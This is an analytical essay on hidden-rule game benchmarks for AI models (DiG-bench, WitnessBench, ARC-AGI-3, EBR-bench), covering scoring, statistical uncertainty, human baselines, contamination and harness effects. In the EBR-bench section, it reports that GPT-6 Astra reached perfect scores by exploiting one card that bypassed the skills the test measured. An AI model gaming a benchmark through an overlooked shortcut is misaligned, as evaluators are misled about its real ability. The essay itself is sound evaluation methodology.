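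WitnessBench uses the same formula, but its human baseline is the average number of actions in successful plays by members of Ning and colleagues' own team who hadn't seen the rules. An RHAE of 30 on WitnessBench is therefore relative to a different group of people than an RHAE of 30 on ARC-AGI-3, and the two baselines are calculated differently.

### Limits on money, time and moves

Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. On DiG-bench, most models on commercial interfaces had a budget of $200 per game, GPT-5.5 had $100, and most of the open models had 12 hours. A run that reached its limit counted as a loss. An agentic harness that uses more money or time on each move reaches the limit after fewer moves, so the limit could hide some of the benefit of tools.

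WitnessBench limits a model to 300 actions per level and 1,000 calls per game. The call limit is much tighter for a model that checks the effect of every action before sending the next. Such a model needs 300 calls to use up a level's actions, and would run out of calls on the fourth level if each of the first three took nearly 300. A model that always sends 16 actions at a time needs only 19 calls to use up a level's actions.

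The ARC-AGI-3 testing policy caps spending on a semi-private run at $10,000. ARC Prize evidently made an exception for GPT-6 Astra, whose published runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A model held to the normal limit could have played much less, particularly in the Standard harness, where most runs cost more.

### Whether counting actions punishes good experiments

Under RHAE, a model loses credit only when it uses more actions than the human reference count. Those counts come from people who were also playing for the first time, so they include actions used to explore. A model can also think, and run any code its harness permits, without using an action until its budget runs out.

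An extra experiment lowers the game score less on an early level than on a later one. In the toy game, the careful player pressed key 2 an extra time to see whether it worked in both directions, and won in ten moves instead of eight. If the human reference was eight, the level score would be (8/10)², or 64%. On level 1 of a five-level game, this would take 2.4 points off the game score. If the player had skipped the test and therefore needed 25 actions on level 5 instead of the reference 20, the level score would again be 64%, but the game score would drop by 12 points.

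The weighting therefore rewards early learning, as long as the knowledge is useful later. It is less favourable to a player who has to experiment with a new mechanism on the last level. Because of the cap, a player who explores thoroughly and then plays far better than people gets little credit for the improvement.

A player can only make this trade-off if it knows that the number of actions affects its score. WitnessBench's instructions mention an efficiency score, but according to OpenAI, models playing ARC-AGI-3 aren't told how they will be scored. A model may then lose points for carefully checking its theory before moving on, as a good experimenter would.

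DiG-bench has the opposite risk, that a model might win by trying everything the limits allow. There is little sign of this in the results. On levels that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and people completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. This excludes the levels Gemini lost, where it may have pressed keys much less sensibly.

The ARC-AGI-3 rule that penalizes experiments most is a cutoff meant to save money. In the procedure that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, the tester stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The report calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level that took more actions than that would earn at most 4% of its credit. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on one never reaches the next. Suppose a model would need six times the human number of actions to understand the first of five levels, and would then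 match the human number on the other four. It would score 93.5% without the cutoff and zero with it.

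## What a win rate can and cannot show

DiG-bench gives a model credit for a game only if it completes every level. Eight models played all 70 games in the basic harness. Opus 5 came first with 50 wins, and Qwen 3.6 27B came last with one. Battleday and colleagues collected the results between 13 May and 11 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 came out, so the results cover only models available by that summer.

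### How precise is 50 out of 70?

Fifty wins out of 70 is 71%. As an estimate of how often Opus 5 would win new games of the same kind, this comes from a fairly small sample. For a win rate p in n games, the ends of a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For some of the DiG-bench results, this gives:

| Result | Win rate | 95% interval |
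|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 50 of 70 | 71% | 60% to 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 70 | 26% | 17% to 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, 1 of 70 | 1.4% | 0.3% to 7.7% |
| Opus 5 on the hardest tier, 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |

The last row relies on Clark, who reports a win rate of 0.2 for Opus 5 on tier 7, or two wins if the tier has ten games. The order of the first three models is reliable, but the tier 7 result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from very low to one half.

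The formula treats the games as a random draw from a larger collection, although the team invented them and aimed for the limit of what models could do. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which games were included, but not for the designers' preferences.

Luck also affects the win rate because most models played each game only once. Suppose Opus 5 is certain to win 40 of the 70 games, certain to lose ten, and has an even chance in each of the other 20. It would win 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2. A rerun on the same games could easily produce any total from 46 to 54.

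Comparing two models requires knowing which games each of them won. Suppose another model wins 43 games, seven fewer than Opus 5. If Opus 5 also won all 43, the models' results differ on only seven games, all won by Opus 5. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result only 1.6% of the time. If instead Opus 5 won 17 games that the other model lost, and lost ten that the other model won, the totals would be the same, but equally good models would differ by at least that much about 25% of the time.

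Some of the losses are unfinished games. Kimi K3 reached its time limit in six basic runs. Fable 5, which played only the 20 hardest games, reached its $200 limit in five runs, so its win rate on those games depends partly on the price of its tokens.

More runs reduce only some of this uncertainty. On WitnessBench, Ning and colleagues ran each of the 17 private games five times. Each game has 20 levels, so a model could solve up to 1,700 levels across the five runs. Fable 5, the best of 18 models, solved 414, or 24%. If the 1,700 levels were independent trials, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. They aren't independent, because they involve only 17 hidden rules and a model that fails one level never gets to try the later ones. Running the same games again would show how much a model's play varies, but not how typical the 17 rules are.

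### How the choice of games sets the number

A win rate also depends on how hard the games are. In the published card game *Slay the Spire*, the best models win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest (Chen, 2026, *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*). Changing the mix of settings could move the overall rate anywhere between those figures.

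Results differ even more between the two hidden-rule benchmarks. Opus 5 won 71% of its DiG-bench games but completed 2 of its 85 runs on WitnessBench, so neither figure is a general rate at which it discovers rules. Either benchmark can still rank models that play under the same conditions.

Sorting the games into tiers by the models' own results can also make equally hard games appear to differ in difficulty. Suppose 40 games are equally hard and a model has an even chance of winning each. After one run, a researcher puts the 20 games it won in an easy tier and the 20 it lost in a hard tier. The model's score is then 100% on the easy tier and 0% on the hard tier, but in a second run it would win about half the games in each.

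DiG-bench's tiers are based on results from several models, which makes this effect smaller. Some games are probably still in tier 7 because models had bad luck with them. The original models' scores on that tier would then be slightly too low, and comparing a later model with them would exaggerate progress. If the basic runs determined the tiers, the agentic harnesses should also have had a slight advantage on tiers 6 and 7, but they did not improve results there.

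Battleday and colleagues also combine the models by taking the best result for each game. Together, the eight models in the basic harness won 57 of the 70 games, including 9 of the 20 in the top two tiers. This is a useful estimate of how many games at least one model could win that summer, but combining eight sets of attempts raises the total by itself. If eight models each have an independent 20% chance of winning a game, at least one of them will win it 83% of the time.

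Even an accurate win rate leaves out how much experience a model needed, which is why ARC Prize counts actions as well.

### What the human results mean

For each DiG-bench game, at least one person won on their first attempt. This doesn't establish an average human win rate or show that any one person beat every game.

Suppose three people play the same three games, and each wins a different one. Each game has a human winner, but the average win rate is 33%.

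Clark's newsletter compares a 20% success rate on tier 7 with "the fact individual humans were able to get 100% on the tests", which confuses people having beaten every game with a human score of 100%. The main chart in the DiG-bench paper makes this mistake easy. It has a dashed line across the top to mark that people beat every game, and next to the models' scores the line looks like a human score.

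The 57 games that at least one model won are a closer match for the human result, which also counts a game as beaten if any player beat it. But the comparison still isn't fair without the number of human attempts, which Battleday and colleagues don't report. If ten people each have a 30% chance of winning a game, at least one will win 97% of the time. With two people, that falls to 51%.

The players were not typical of the public either. The team recruited them through personal and professional networks, academics and puzzle-solving communities, and they tended to enjoy puzzles. Some plays took more than an hour. A "first attempt" means only that the person had never played that particular game. Someone who had played other DiG-bench games could have learned what sort of thing to look for, while a model starts each game with a fresh context.

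Clark expects models to reach human parity on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027, but it isn't clear what would count as parity. If it means winning all 70 games, Opus 5 was 20 short. If it means doing as well as the average recruited player, Opus 5 may already have reached it, but nobody can tell from the published results.

Other benchmarks do have a human average. The research institute Ai2 reports that human scientists with advanced degrees succeed about 70% of the time on the harder tasks in DiscoveryWorld, compared with about 20% for some of the best systems. To get a human average for DiG-bench, the team could assign games to people at random and count giving up as a loss.

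### Private games and familiar games

A win is better evidence of discovery if the model hasn't seen the game before. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro won similar shares of the 21 public and 49 private games. This suggests the two sets are about equally hard, although with so few games, a difference of up to about 22 percentage points could be chance.

Comparing Gemini's results on the public and private games gives weak evidence about contamination, which is when test material gets into a model's training data. The games came out in August 2026, and the runs ended on 11 August, so Gemini had little or no opportunity to train on the public ones. The comparison will be more useful for later models, because one that does much better on the public games than on the private ones has probably learned something about the public games in training.

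The games are also only partly private. The team tested closed models through Google's and Amazon's interfaces, so those companies' servers received the games' strings and the models' moves. ARC Prize uses the term "semi-private" for ARC-AGI-3 games exposed in this way. The team also ran open models on its own servers, which avoids this exposure.

Old published games may be less contaminated than one might expect. The company Quesma (2026) looked for signs that models already knew the solutions to *Baba Is You*, a popular puzzle game, and found none. It contrasts this result with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. But a model that can't recite a solution may still know the game's rules, and that knowledge is most of what it needs in a hidden-rule game.

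A model can also get practice from games that resemble the test. Battleday and colleagues suspect that this explains why recent models do so well at experimenting. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning in a great many environments, and a short new game may resemble a mix of tasks the model has already practised. The model would then be familiar with the kind of task in DiG-bench even though the games themselves were new to it.

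### What training on hidden-rule games changed

Ning and colleagues tested directly whether such practice helps. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on the 22 public games of WitnessGym, none of which shares a rule with the private test games. In each of 30 rounds, the model played every game eight times. It earned 1 point for each level it solved and 0.5 for solving all ten levels of a game, but nothing for stating the correct rule. It lost 0.005 for each call to the model.

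On the private games, the model's RHAE over the first five levels rose from 2.1 to 5.4. The number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700, or from 0.8 to 1.4 per run. The same training did not help the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

The score more than doubled but remained very low. The researchers trained and tested the model with its thinking mode off. At its highest reasoning setting, the untrained model scores 6.4 on the same games and solves 112 levels. The settings differ, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it suggests that training for about 950 hours of GPU time improved the model roughly as much as letting it think for longer would have.

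Some of the gain may also come from skills that have little to do with discovery. The training and test games share a format, so a model could improve by learning to draw legal paths and waste fewer actions.

To see whether the improvement extended beyond path puzzles, Ning and colleagues ran the model on four outside tests, this time with thinking on:

| Test | What the figure measures | Before training | After training | Reported gain |
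|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Messages in newly invented ciphers decrypted exactly | 73.8% | 78.6% | 4.8 |
| PhysGym, with the least background information | Physics problems solved | 44.7% | 48.1% | 3.4 |
| WILT | Candidate rules eliminated in five tests | 86.3% | 88.6% | 2.3 |
| *Failing to Falsify* | Tests that don't fit the model's own guess | 50.7% | 55.4% | 6.1 |

(The last gain is larger than the difference between the two columns because it compares matched games, on which the untrained model scored about 49%.)

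The mean gain was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 6.2. Among the individual tests, only CipherBank and WILT had intervals that clearly excluded zero. After 10 rounds of training instead of 20, the mean gain was 1.6 points and could have been due to chance.

The mean is hard to interpret because the four figures measure different things. The first two are success rates, the WILT figure measures how informative the model's experiments are, and the *Failing to Falsify* figure measures how critically the model tests its guesses. A model can test its guesses less critically and still find more rules, as Qwen3-32B did in the earlier results, so a six-point gain in critical testing is not equivalent to a six-point gain in success rate.

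Path puzzles have little in common with ciphers or physics, so something the model learned seems to carry over. A model trained for as long on games with known rules would make a good comparison. If it improved just as much on the outside tests, the first model's gain would come from general practice at careful reasoning, not from practice at finding rules.

The result means that keeping a game private no longer guarantees that a model hasn't practised for it. A developer could raise its model's score on unseen rules by training on public games of the same kind. If the model also improved on unrelated tests, it would have become better at discovery more broadly; otherwise, it would mostly have become better at the format. A win rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so developers would need to report scores on both the benchmark and unrelated tests, and describe the training.

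### Winning a game and getting better with practice

A DiG-bench game is one continuous session. A model that wins all the levels has usually carried some knowledge from the early levels to the later ones, but it doesn't have to keep that knowledge once the game ends. The next game starts with an empty history.

EBR-bench, from the research group Epoch AI, tests learning over a much longer period. The model repeatedly plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game. The model gets the rulebook, so this is not a hidden-rule game, but it has to find good strategies and discover which 21 objectives score points. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose a game that works as text so that weak vision wouldn't be the main obstacle.

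Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no learning. The models played the game 10 or 30 times, were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, and could take notes, but the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat. Newer models scored higher than those from a year earlier only because they started out better.

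The models' main weakness was managing fatigue. In this game, taking fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and plays around 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played about 7.7 rounds, not many more than the 5.3 played by someone acting at random. The models also tried few decks, although a strong deck can score twice as much as a weak one. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

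To separate learning from a good start, Epoch AI introduced a learning score. One group of runs has eight practice playthroughs followed by two that count. In another, the model has to score as well as it can in just two. The learning score is the difference between the best counted results:

learning score = best of two after practice − best of two without practice.

A new model may win more hidden-rule games because it learns faster or because its first guesses are better, and the win rate alone doesn't show which. Subtracting a model's score without practice from its score after practice would show how much it learned. A model that scores 11 without practice and 12 after it has learned very little, while one that goes from 5 to 10 has learned a lot, even though it finishes lower.

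The July result was out of date within five months. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. In December, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

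The comparison with people is only approximate. Thirteen people completed Epoch AI's human study, spending up to 60 hours each. Because a person can't replay a game without remembering it, their learning score compares their final two playthroughs with their own first two. Participants knew that their early playthroughs wouldn't count, which could have made them try less hard at first and inflated their apparent learning. Epoch AI read the records and found no sign of this.

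GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the benchmark was supposed to test, so Epoch AI banned it, although the best human player had used it too. Finding the card was arguably a good discovery, since earlier models had missed it. But exploiting it can produce the same score as mastering the whole game. A win in a hidden-rule game may also come from a shortcut that the designers overlooked.

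Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, concluded that even the newer models could carry lessons forward only through written notes and summaries of the earlier conversation. It found that the models often left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategies. Epoch AI agreed that the models learn this way but declined to make them tidy their notes, because it considers doing so unprompted part of the ability being tested.

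DiG-bench could borrow this approach. After a model wins a game, testers could start a new session with new levels under the same rules and give the model only the notes it had written. If it won faster than a copy without notes, it would have recorded what it learned in a form it could reuse.

### Do these scores predict research ability?

Battleday and colleagues present DiG-bench as a measure of an ability that science depends on, though they acknowledge that finding the rules of a game is only one kind of discovery. Clark goes further and expects AI systems to begin improving themselves in earnest once models match people on the benchmark. There is little direct evidence that the two are linked.

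The WitnessGym experiment comes closest to linking hidden-rule games with scientific discovery, because training on the games improved results on other tests. But those tests were also short, artificial problems with known answers. A player in a hidden-rule game can assume that a rule exists, that the available moves are enough to find it, and that the game will signal success. A scientist often can't assume any of these, and also has to choose a question worth asking and deal with noisy measurements.

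Tests of research work give more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress on tasks relevant to AI research. Early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) suggests that AI cannot yet automate that research. Models can improve quickly at individual tasks without being able to run a whole project.

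High scores on other benchmarks have not guaranteed good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Researchers could test whether skill at hidden-rule games is linked to research ability by giving both kinds of task to models with similar general capabilities and checking whether the better players also do better research. The models need to be similar because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so DiG-bench scores would probably rise along with research results even if the two abilities had little to do with each other. The eight models with complete DiG-bench results are too few, and too different in overall strength, for this comparison.

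## How text-only games compare with visual reasoning tests

The best-known hidden-rule games are those in ARC-AGI-3, which people play as moving pictures. Battleday and colleagues offer DiG-bench partly as an alternative because they think ARC-AGI-3 tests visual perception as well as discovery. Whether they are right depends on what made the games hard for models. During 2026, the games stopped being hard for the strongest models.

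### What an ARC-AGI-3 player sees

Each game shows the player a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on any cell, though each game offers only some of these. Nothing on the board moves until the player acts. One action may produce several frames, which people see as a short animation, such as an object sliding across the board.

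The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. At launch, the official prompt contained only the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions on how to reply. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, every game has at least six levels, and the easy first level teaches the basic controls without words. The designers publish each game under a four-character code, such as LS20, because its working name might hint at the goal.

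The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge. Players should expect objects to hold together and collide, recognise symmetry, tell inside from outside, have a rough sense of gravity and bouncing, and notice when something on the board seems to pursue a goal.

People see ARC-AGI-3 as a coloured picture, while models in the official test receive numbers. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the input as a grid of colour indices with no list of objects. Suppose a solid four-by-four block slides four cells to the right. A person sees a square move, but the model receives two grids of 4,096 numbers that differ in 32 places, and it has to work out that one object accounts for all 32 changes. If the block slides one cell, only eight numbers change, four at each edge, and those in the middle of the block stay the same.

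The ARC Prize Foundation had around ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed the first time they saw them. As in DiG-bench, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

### Five tests side by side

| Test | What the solver receives | Own experiments | Goal | Score | Human reference |
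|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 64×64 frames, as pictures for people and usually as numbers for models | Yes | Hidden | RHAE | The median first-time player among those who finished each level |
| Static ARC | Pairs of coloured grids, as pictures or numbers | No | Given: produce the missing grid | Share of grids exactly right within two attempts | More than 400 people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
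| Bongard-LOGO | Two sets of line drawings | No | Given: classify new drawings | Share classified correctly | People's accuracy on the same kind of problem |
| DiG-bench | A short string | Yes, with a sandbox in many games | Hidden | Share of games won | At least one person won each game |
| WitnessBench | A board of characters with a legend | Yes | Partly given: draw a valid path | RHAE | Average of successful plays by the researchers' own team |

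Subtracting one score from another doesn't show how much harder visual input makes a task, because the tests differ in too many other ways. For example, Opus 5 won 71% of the DiG-bench games and scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but only the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the model used.

Static ARC and ARC-AGI-3 are more alike because both use coloured grids and much of the same core knowledge, though ARC-AGI-3 adds experiments, memory and a hidden goal. WitnessBench and ARC-AGI-3 share a scoring formula and a two-dimensional board, but WitnessBench labels the objects and tells the player roughly what to do. DiG-bench and ARC-AGI-3 both hide the goal, but their games have no rules in common. DiG-bench tries to address this by rewriting some of ARC-AGI-3's games.

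### Five ARC-AGI-3 games rewritten as strings

Battleday and colleagues built text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, imitating their logic in short strings. These versions are not part of DiG-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro played them without knowing the rules and cleared every level. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the same model scored 0.40% on its semi-private games.

Gemini averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47. The medians were almost identical, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people. With five levels, step counts like these would produce exactly that pattern:

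| | Steps on each of five levels | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10, 20, 23, 25, 157 | 47 | 23 |
| Gemini | 15, 20, 24, 30, 56 | 29 | 24 |

The hypothetical people do slightly better than Gemini on most levels and get badly stuck on one. The real averages probably differ for a similar reason, so they don't show that Gemini was more efficient on a typical level. The averages still show that people had no clear advantage, although people use far fewer actions than Gemini on the original games.

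Battleday and colleagues suggest that the original ARC-AGI-3 games may be hard partly because of perception and other features of their environment. They call the rewritten games a crude way to check this, and several other explanations are possible.

Some of the games' logic changed along with the display. In a two-dimensional room, a player can walk round a wall to reach a key. On a single line the player can't, so the designer has to remove the wall, let the player jump it, or add another mechanism. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't match the games exactly, because part of the puzzle in the originals is spatial. Gemini may therefore have done well because it no longer had to plan a route, even if it could have read the original board.

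Rewriting the frames as text also means the model doesn't have to find the objects itself, since an object that covers 16 cells of a frame becomes one character in a string. The designer's choice of objects can give away part of the answer, as it can with an object list.

The harness changed too. DiG-bench's basic harness gives the model its own earlier reasoning back. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness did not, and this was one of the two things OpenAI changed when it almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Gemini might have improved a good deal on the originals under DiG-bench's conditions. Only two of the four possible combinations have results here:

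| | Official ARC-AGI-3 set-up | DiG-bench's harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 0.40% on the semi-private games | ? |
| Rewritten strings | ? | All five public games cleared |

These two results come from different games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public set as intentionally easier than the private sets, for both models and people. The five games are also unlikely to be typical of the 25 public ones, because a designer choosing games to turn into strings would tend to avoid the most spatial ones.

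The figures also use the best human play of each game and Gemini's best from runs with both the basic harness and PRO-LONG, which lets the model search its history with code. Counting only the best of several runs raises the number of wins, as it does in the models' combined total on DiG-bench. It also tends to lower the step count, and the side with more attempts benefits more.

Finally, the strings may have made the games harder for people. Someone who can see at a glance that two shapes mirror each other may need many more steps to notice the same relation in a row of letters. The human advantage could then disappear even if the model did not improve. Comparing human step counts on each rewritten game and its original would help check for this, although the levels would have to be of similar length.

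The result still supports another of the team's claims, that the concepts in these ARC-AGI-3 games seem simpler than those in a typical DiG-bench game, at least once they are written as strings. Gemini won 18 of the 70 DiG-bench games, even counting a game as won if any run succeeded. If the five rewritten games were as hard as those, it would have won all five only about 0.1% of the time.

A cleaner test would keep each ARC-AGI-3 game's rules, levels, routes and human reference counts, and change only how the game is shown to the model. The program that runs the game already tracks its objects, so researchers could have it print each object's position, size and colour instead of the frame. If models did much better with this list under the same harness, they must have been losing points because of difficulty finding the objects in the frame.

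### ARC Prize's reply

The ARC Prize Foundation had answered the perception argument before DiG-bench came out. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0.0% on another, BP35. The foundation concludes that neither perception of the frames nor their input format limits models' performance, because the same model could win in the same format with the right strategy.

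The TR87 result shows that a model of that generation can at least partly read frames written as numbers, because a player that couldn't locate anything on the board wouldn't come close to human efficiency.

But besides offering a strategy, the harness let the model run any Python code to retrieve and transform parts of its history. A short program can compare two frames, list the cells that changed and group neighbouring cells of one colour into an object. If Opus 4.6 used code in this way, the harness helped it perceive the board as well as remember and plan. The jump from 0.0% to 97.1% would then be consistent with the code having removed a large obstacle in perception.

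The BP35 result is also inconclusive. Opus 4.6 may have failed there because the board was harder to interpret, the rules were harder to find, or the harness suited a different type of game. Testing the model on TR87 with code that can search the move history but not read the frames would show how much the model relied on code for perception. So the foundation's evidence supports only the claim that a model can sometimes win from these frames with suitable tools.

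### The scores from March to December 2026

Models have since made far more progress on ARC-AGI-3 than a single game could show. The table gives verified scores on the semi-private games and the date each model's result first appeared. For GPT-6 Astra, it gives the best score with each harness.

| First listed | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
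| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(*ARC-AGI-3* gives the March figure as 0.50%, and Zeng and colleagues give it as 0.51%.)

Scores stayed low for some months, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 of their runs to find out why. Then the record rose about fourfold in two weeks in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model completed five public games that no model had previously beaten. ARC Prize had time to test it only at the high reasoning setting, so its score at the maximum setting could differ.

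From September, the left column shows results from the Standard harness, which lets models keep notes. According to the launch prompt, a model's whole reply would also carry over to the next turn, so models could keep notes from the start. The left column is therefore a reasonable guide to progress, though the harness may have changed in smaller ways between July and September.

The latest Standard scores are from ARC Prize's 4 December results, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The top model depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter and was the first model to reach 100%. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness, but this is presumably its adapter score, since its Standard score is much lower.

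Scores near 100% also mean that models now finish levels as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize.

Smaller models have done well with harnesses built for the task. In ARC Prize's annual competition, entries must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card. The agent tested hypotheses with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses, and reusable scripts. Frieder found no single component that explained its performance.

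### What the rise implies for the perception explanation

Models can score highly when they see the game as a grid of numbers, so the format alone doesn't explain why they failed in March. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the vendor Strands Agents reports that its agent beat every level without screenshots. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well with text grids as with images once their harness managed the model's memory.

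That leaves open whether models got better at reading the frames or at everything else. The differences between harnesses suggest that much of the failure came after the models had read the frames. Gemini 4 Argon's score on the same games rose from 49.8% to 97.5% when it could keep its reasoning. In the public game CD82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level by late July, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings. A model that can't make sense of a frame shouldn't gain this much from remembering its reasoning about earlier ones.

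Retained reasoning also helps a model read the board, so some of the improvement may come from fewer misreadings. Suppose a model works out on its third move that a cluster of nines is a door. If it keeps that reasoning, it can look for the door in the next frame instead of interpreting the whole frame again and perhaps getting it wrong.

Scores on static ARC provide a further check, because those puzzles also require a model to find objects in grids. ARC Prize lists both scores for many models:

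| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Both can evidently recognise objects in coloured grids well enough to solve four-fifths of the difficult ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Something other than object recognition must therefore account for most of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, such as exploration or memory. The way ARC Prize ran the models could also explain it, since the page doesn't list the harness used for each score.

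Static ARC and ARC-AGI-3 differ in size and in how familiar they are to models, which weakens the comparison. A static ARC grid has at most 900 cells, less than a quarter of an ARC-AGI-3 frame, and a game may show hundreds of frames. Models have also had practice with the static format. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation describes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, ARC's usual colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour scheme. The foundation suspects that developers have trained models on very large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, by accident or on purpose. A model with that much practice may read a familiar 20×20 grid easily and still struggle with an unfamiliar 64×64 one.

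Similar practice could explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. The public games have been available since March, and a developer could generate many more like them. Training on such games would improve both how a model reads the frames and how it explores, and the final score wouldn't show which had improved more.

The ARC Prize team attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The team describes the model translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote a game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of the board.

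These observations also fit the perception explanation better than ARC Prize suggests. A model that turns a frame into a short list of symbols is doing the work that WitnessBench's legend does for the player. Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, makes this step explicit. It divides the task into state grounding (turning the raw grid into objects and variables that the model can track) and mechanism discovery (finding how an action changes them). The model writes its theory of the game as a program and checks its predictions against the record of play.

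GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the official test and 95.35% on them with Schema. In the Schema runs, games that scored below 80 got a second run at the maximum reasoning setting, and the better result counted. The model's weights were the same, so it already had most of the ability it needed. But Schema supports both state grounding and mechanism discovery, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two had limited the model's score.

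With the Provider Adapter, the strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail on ARC-AGI-3, so trouble perceiving the frames no longer explains failure for them. It may still partly explain the failures of early 2026 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played the rewritten games. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, there is more direct evidence that lost reasoning lowered the score than that misreading the frames did.

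### Is spatial perception a nuisance or part of the test?

Even if researchers knew exactly how many points models lose to perception errors, they might disagree about whether to remove perception from the tests. Battleday and colleagues want to measure discovery. A model that could find a new regularity in a table of results, but not in a picture of coloured blocks, would still be useful to science, and its trouble with the blocks would only hide its ability to discover.

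The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure general intelligence more broadly, defining it as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. People learn new skills in a world of objects and places, so by this definition a system that needs someone else to find the objects for it lacks part of the ability. Another reason to use pictures is that they let the foundation keep out the verbal knowledge that can help a model in DiG-bench.

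ARC Prize hasn't been entirely consistent about perception. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games are turn-based because the intended challenge is reasoning, not perception. Yet when ARC Prize announced a competition prize, it wrote that agents must "perceive, explore, plan, and act". The two statements are compatible if perception is necessary but meant to be easy. Perception is easy for people, but the designers can't assume it is easy for a model that receives 4,096 numbers.

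*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats the original ARC as a computer vision task. It places each grid on a larger canvas and trains a standard image-processing network to turn the input picture into the output picture. The network doesn't use language and isn't pretrained on other data. It learns from ARC's training puzzles, then trains briefly on the examples in each new puzzle. The method solved 60.4% of the evaluation puzzles.

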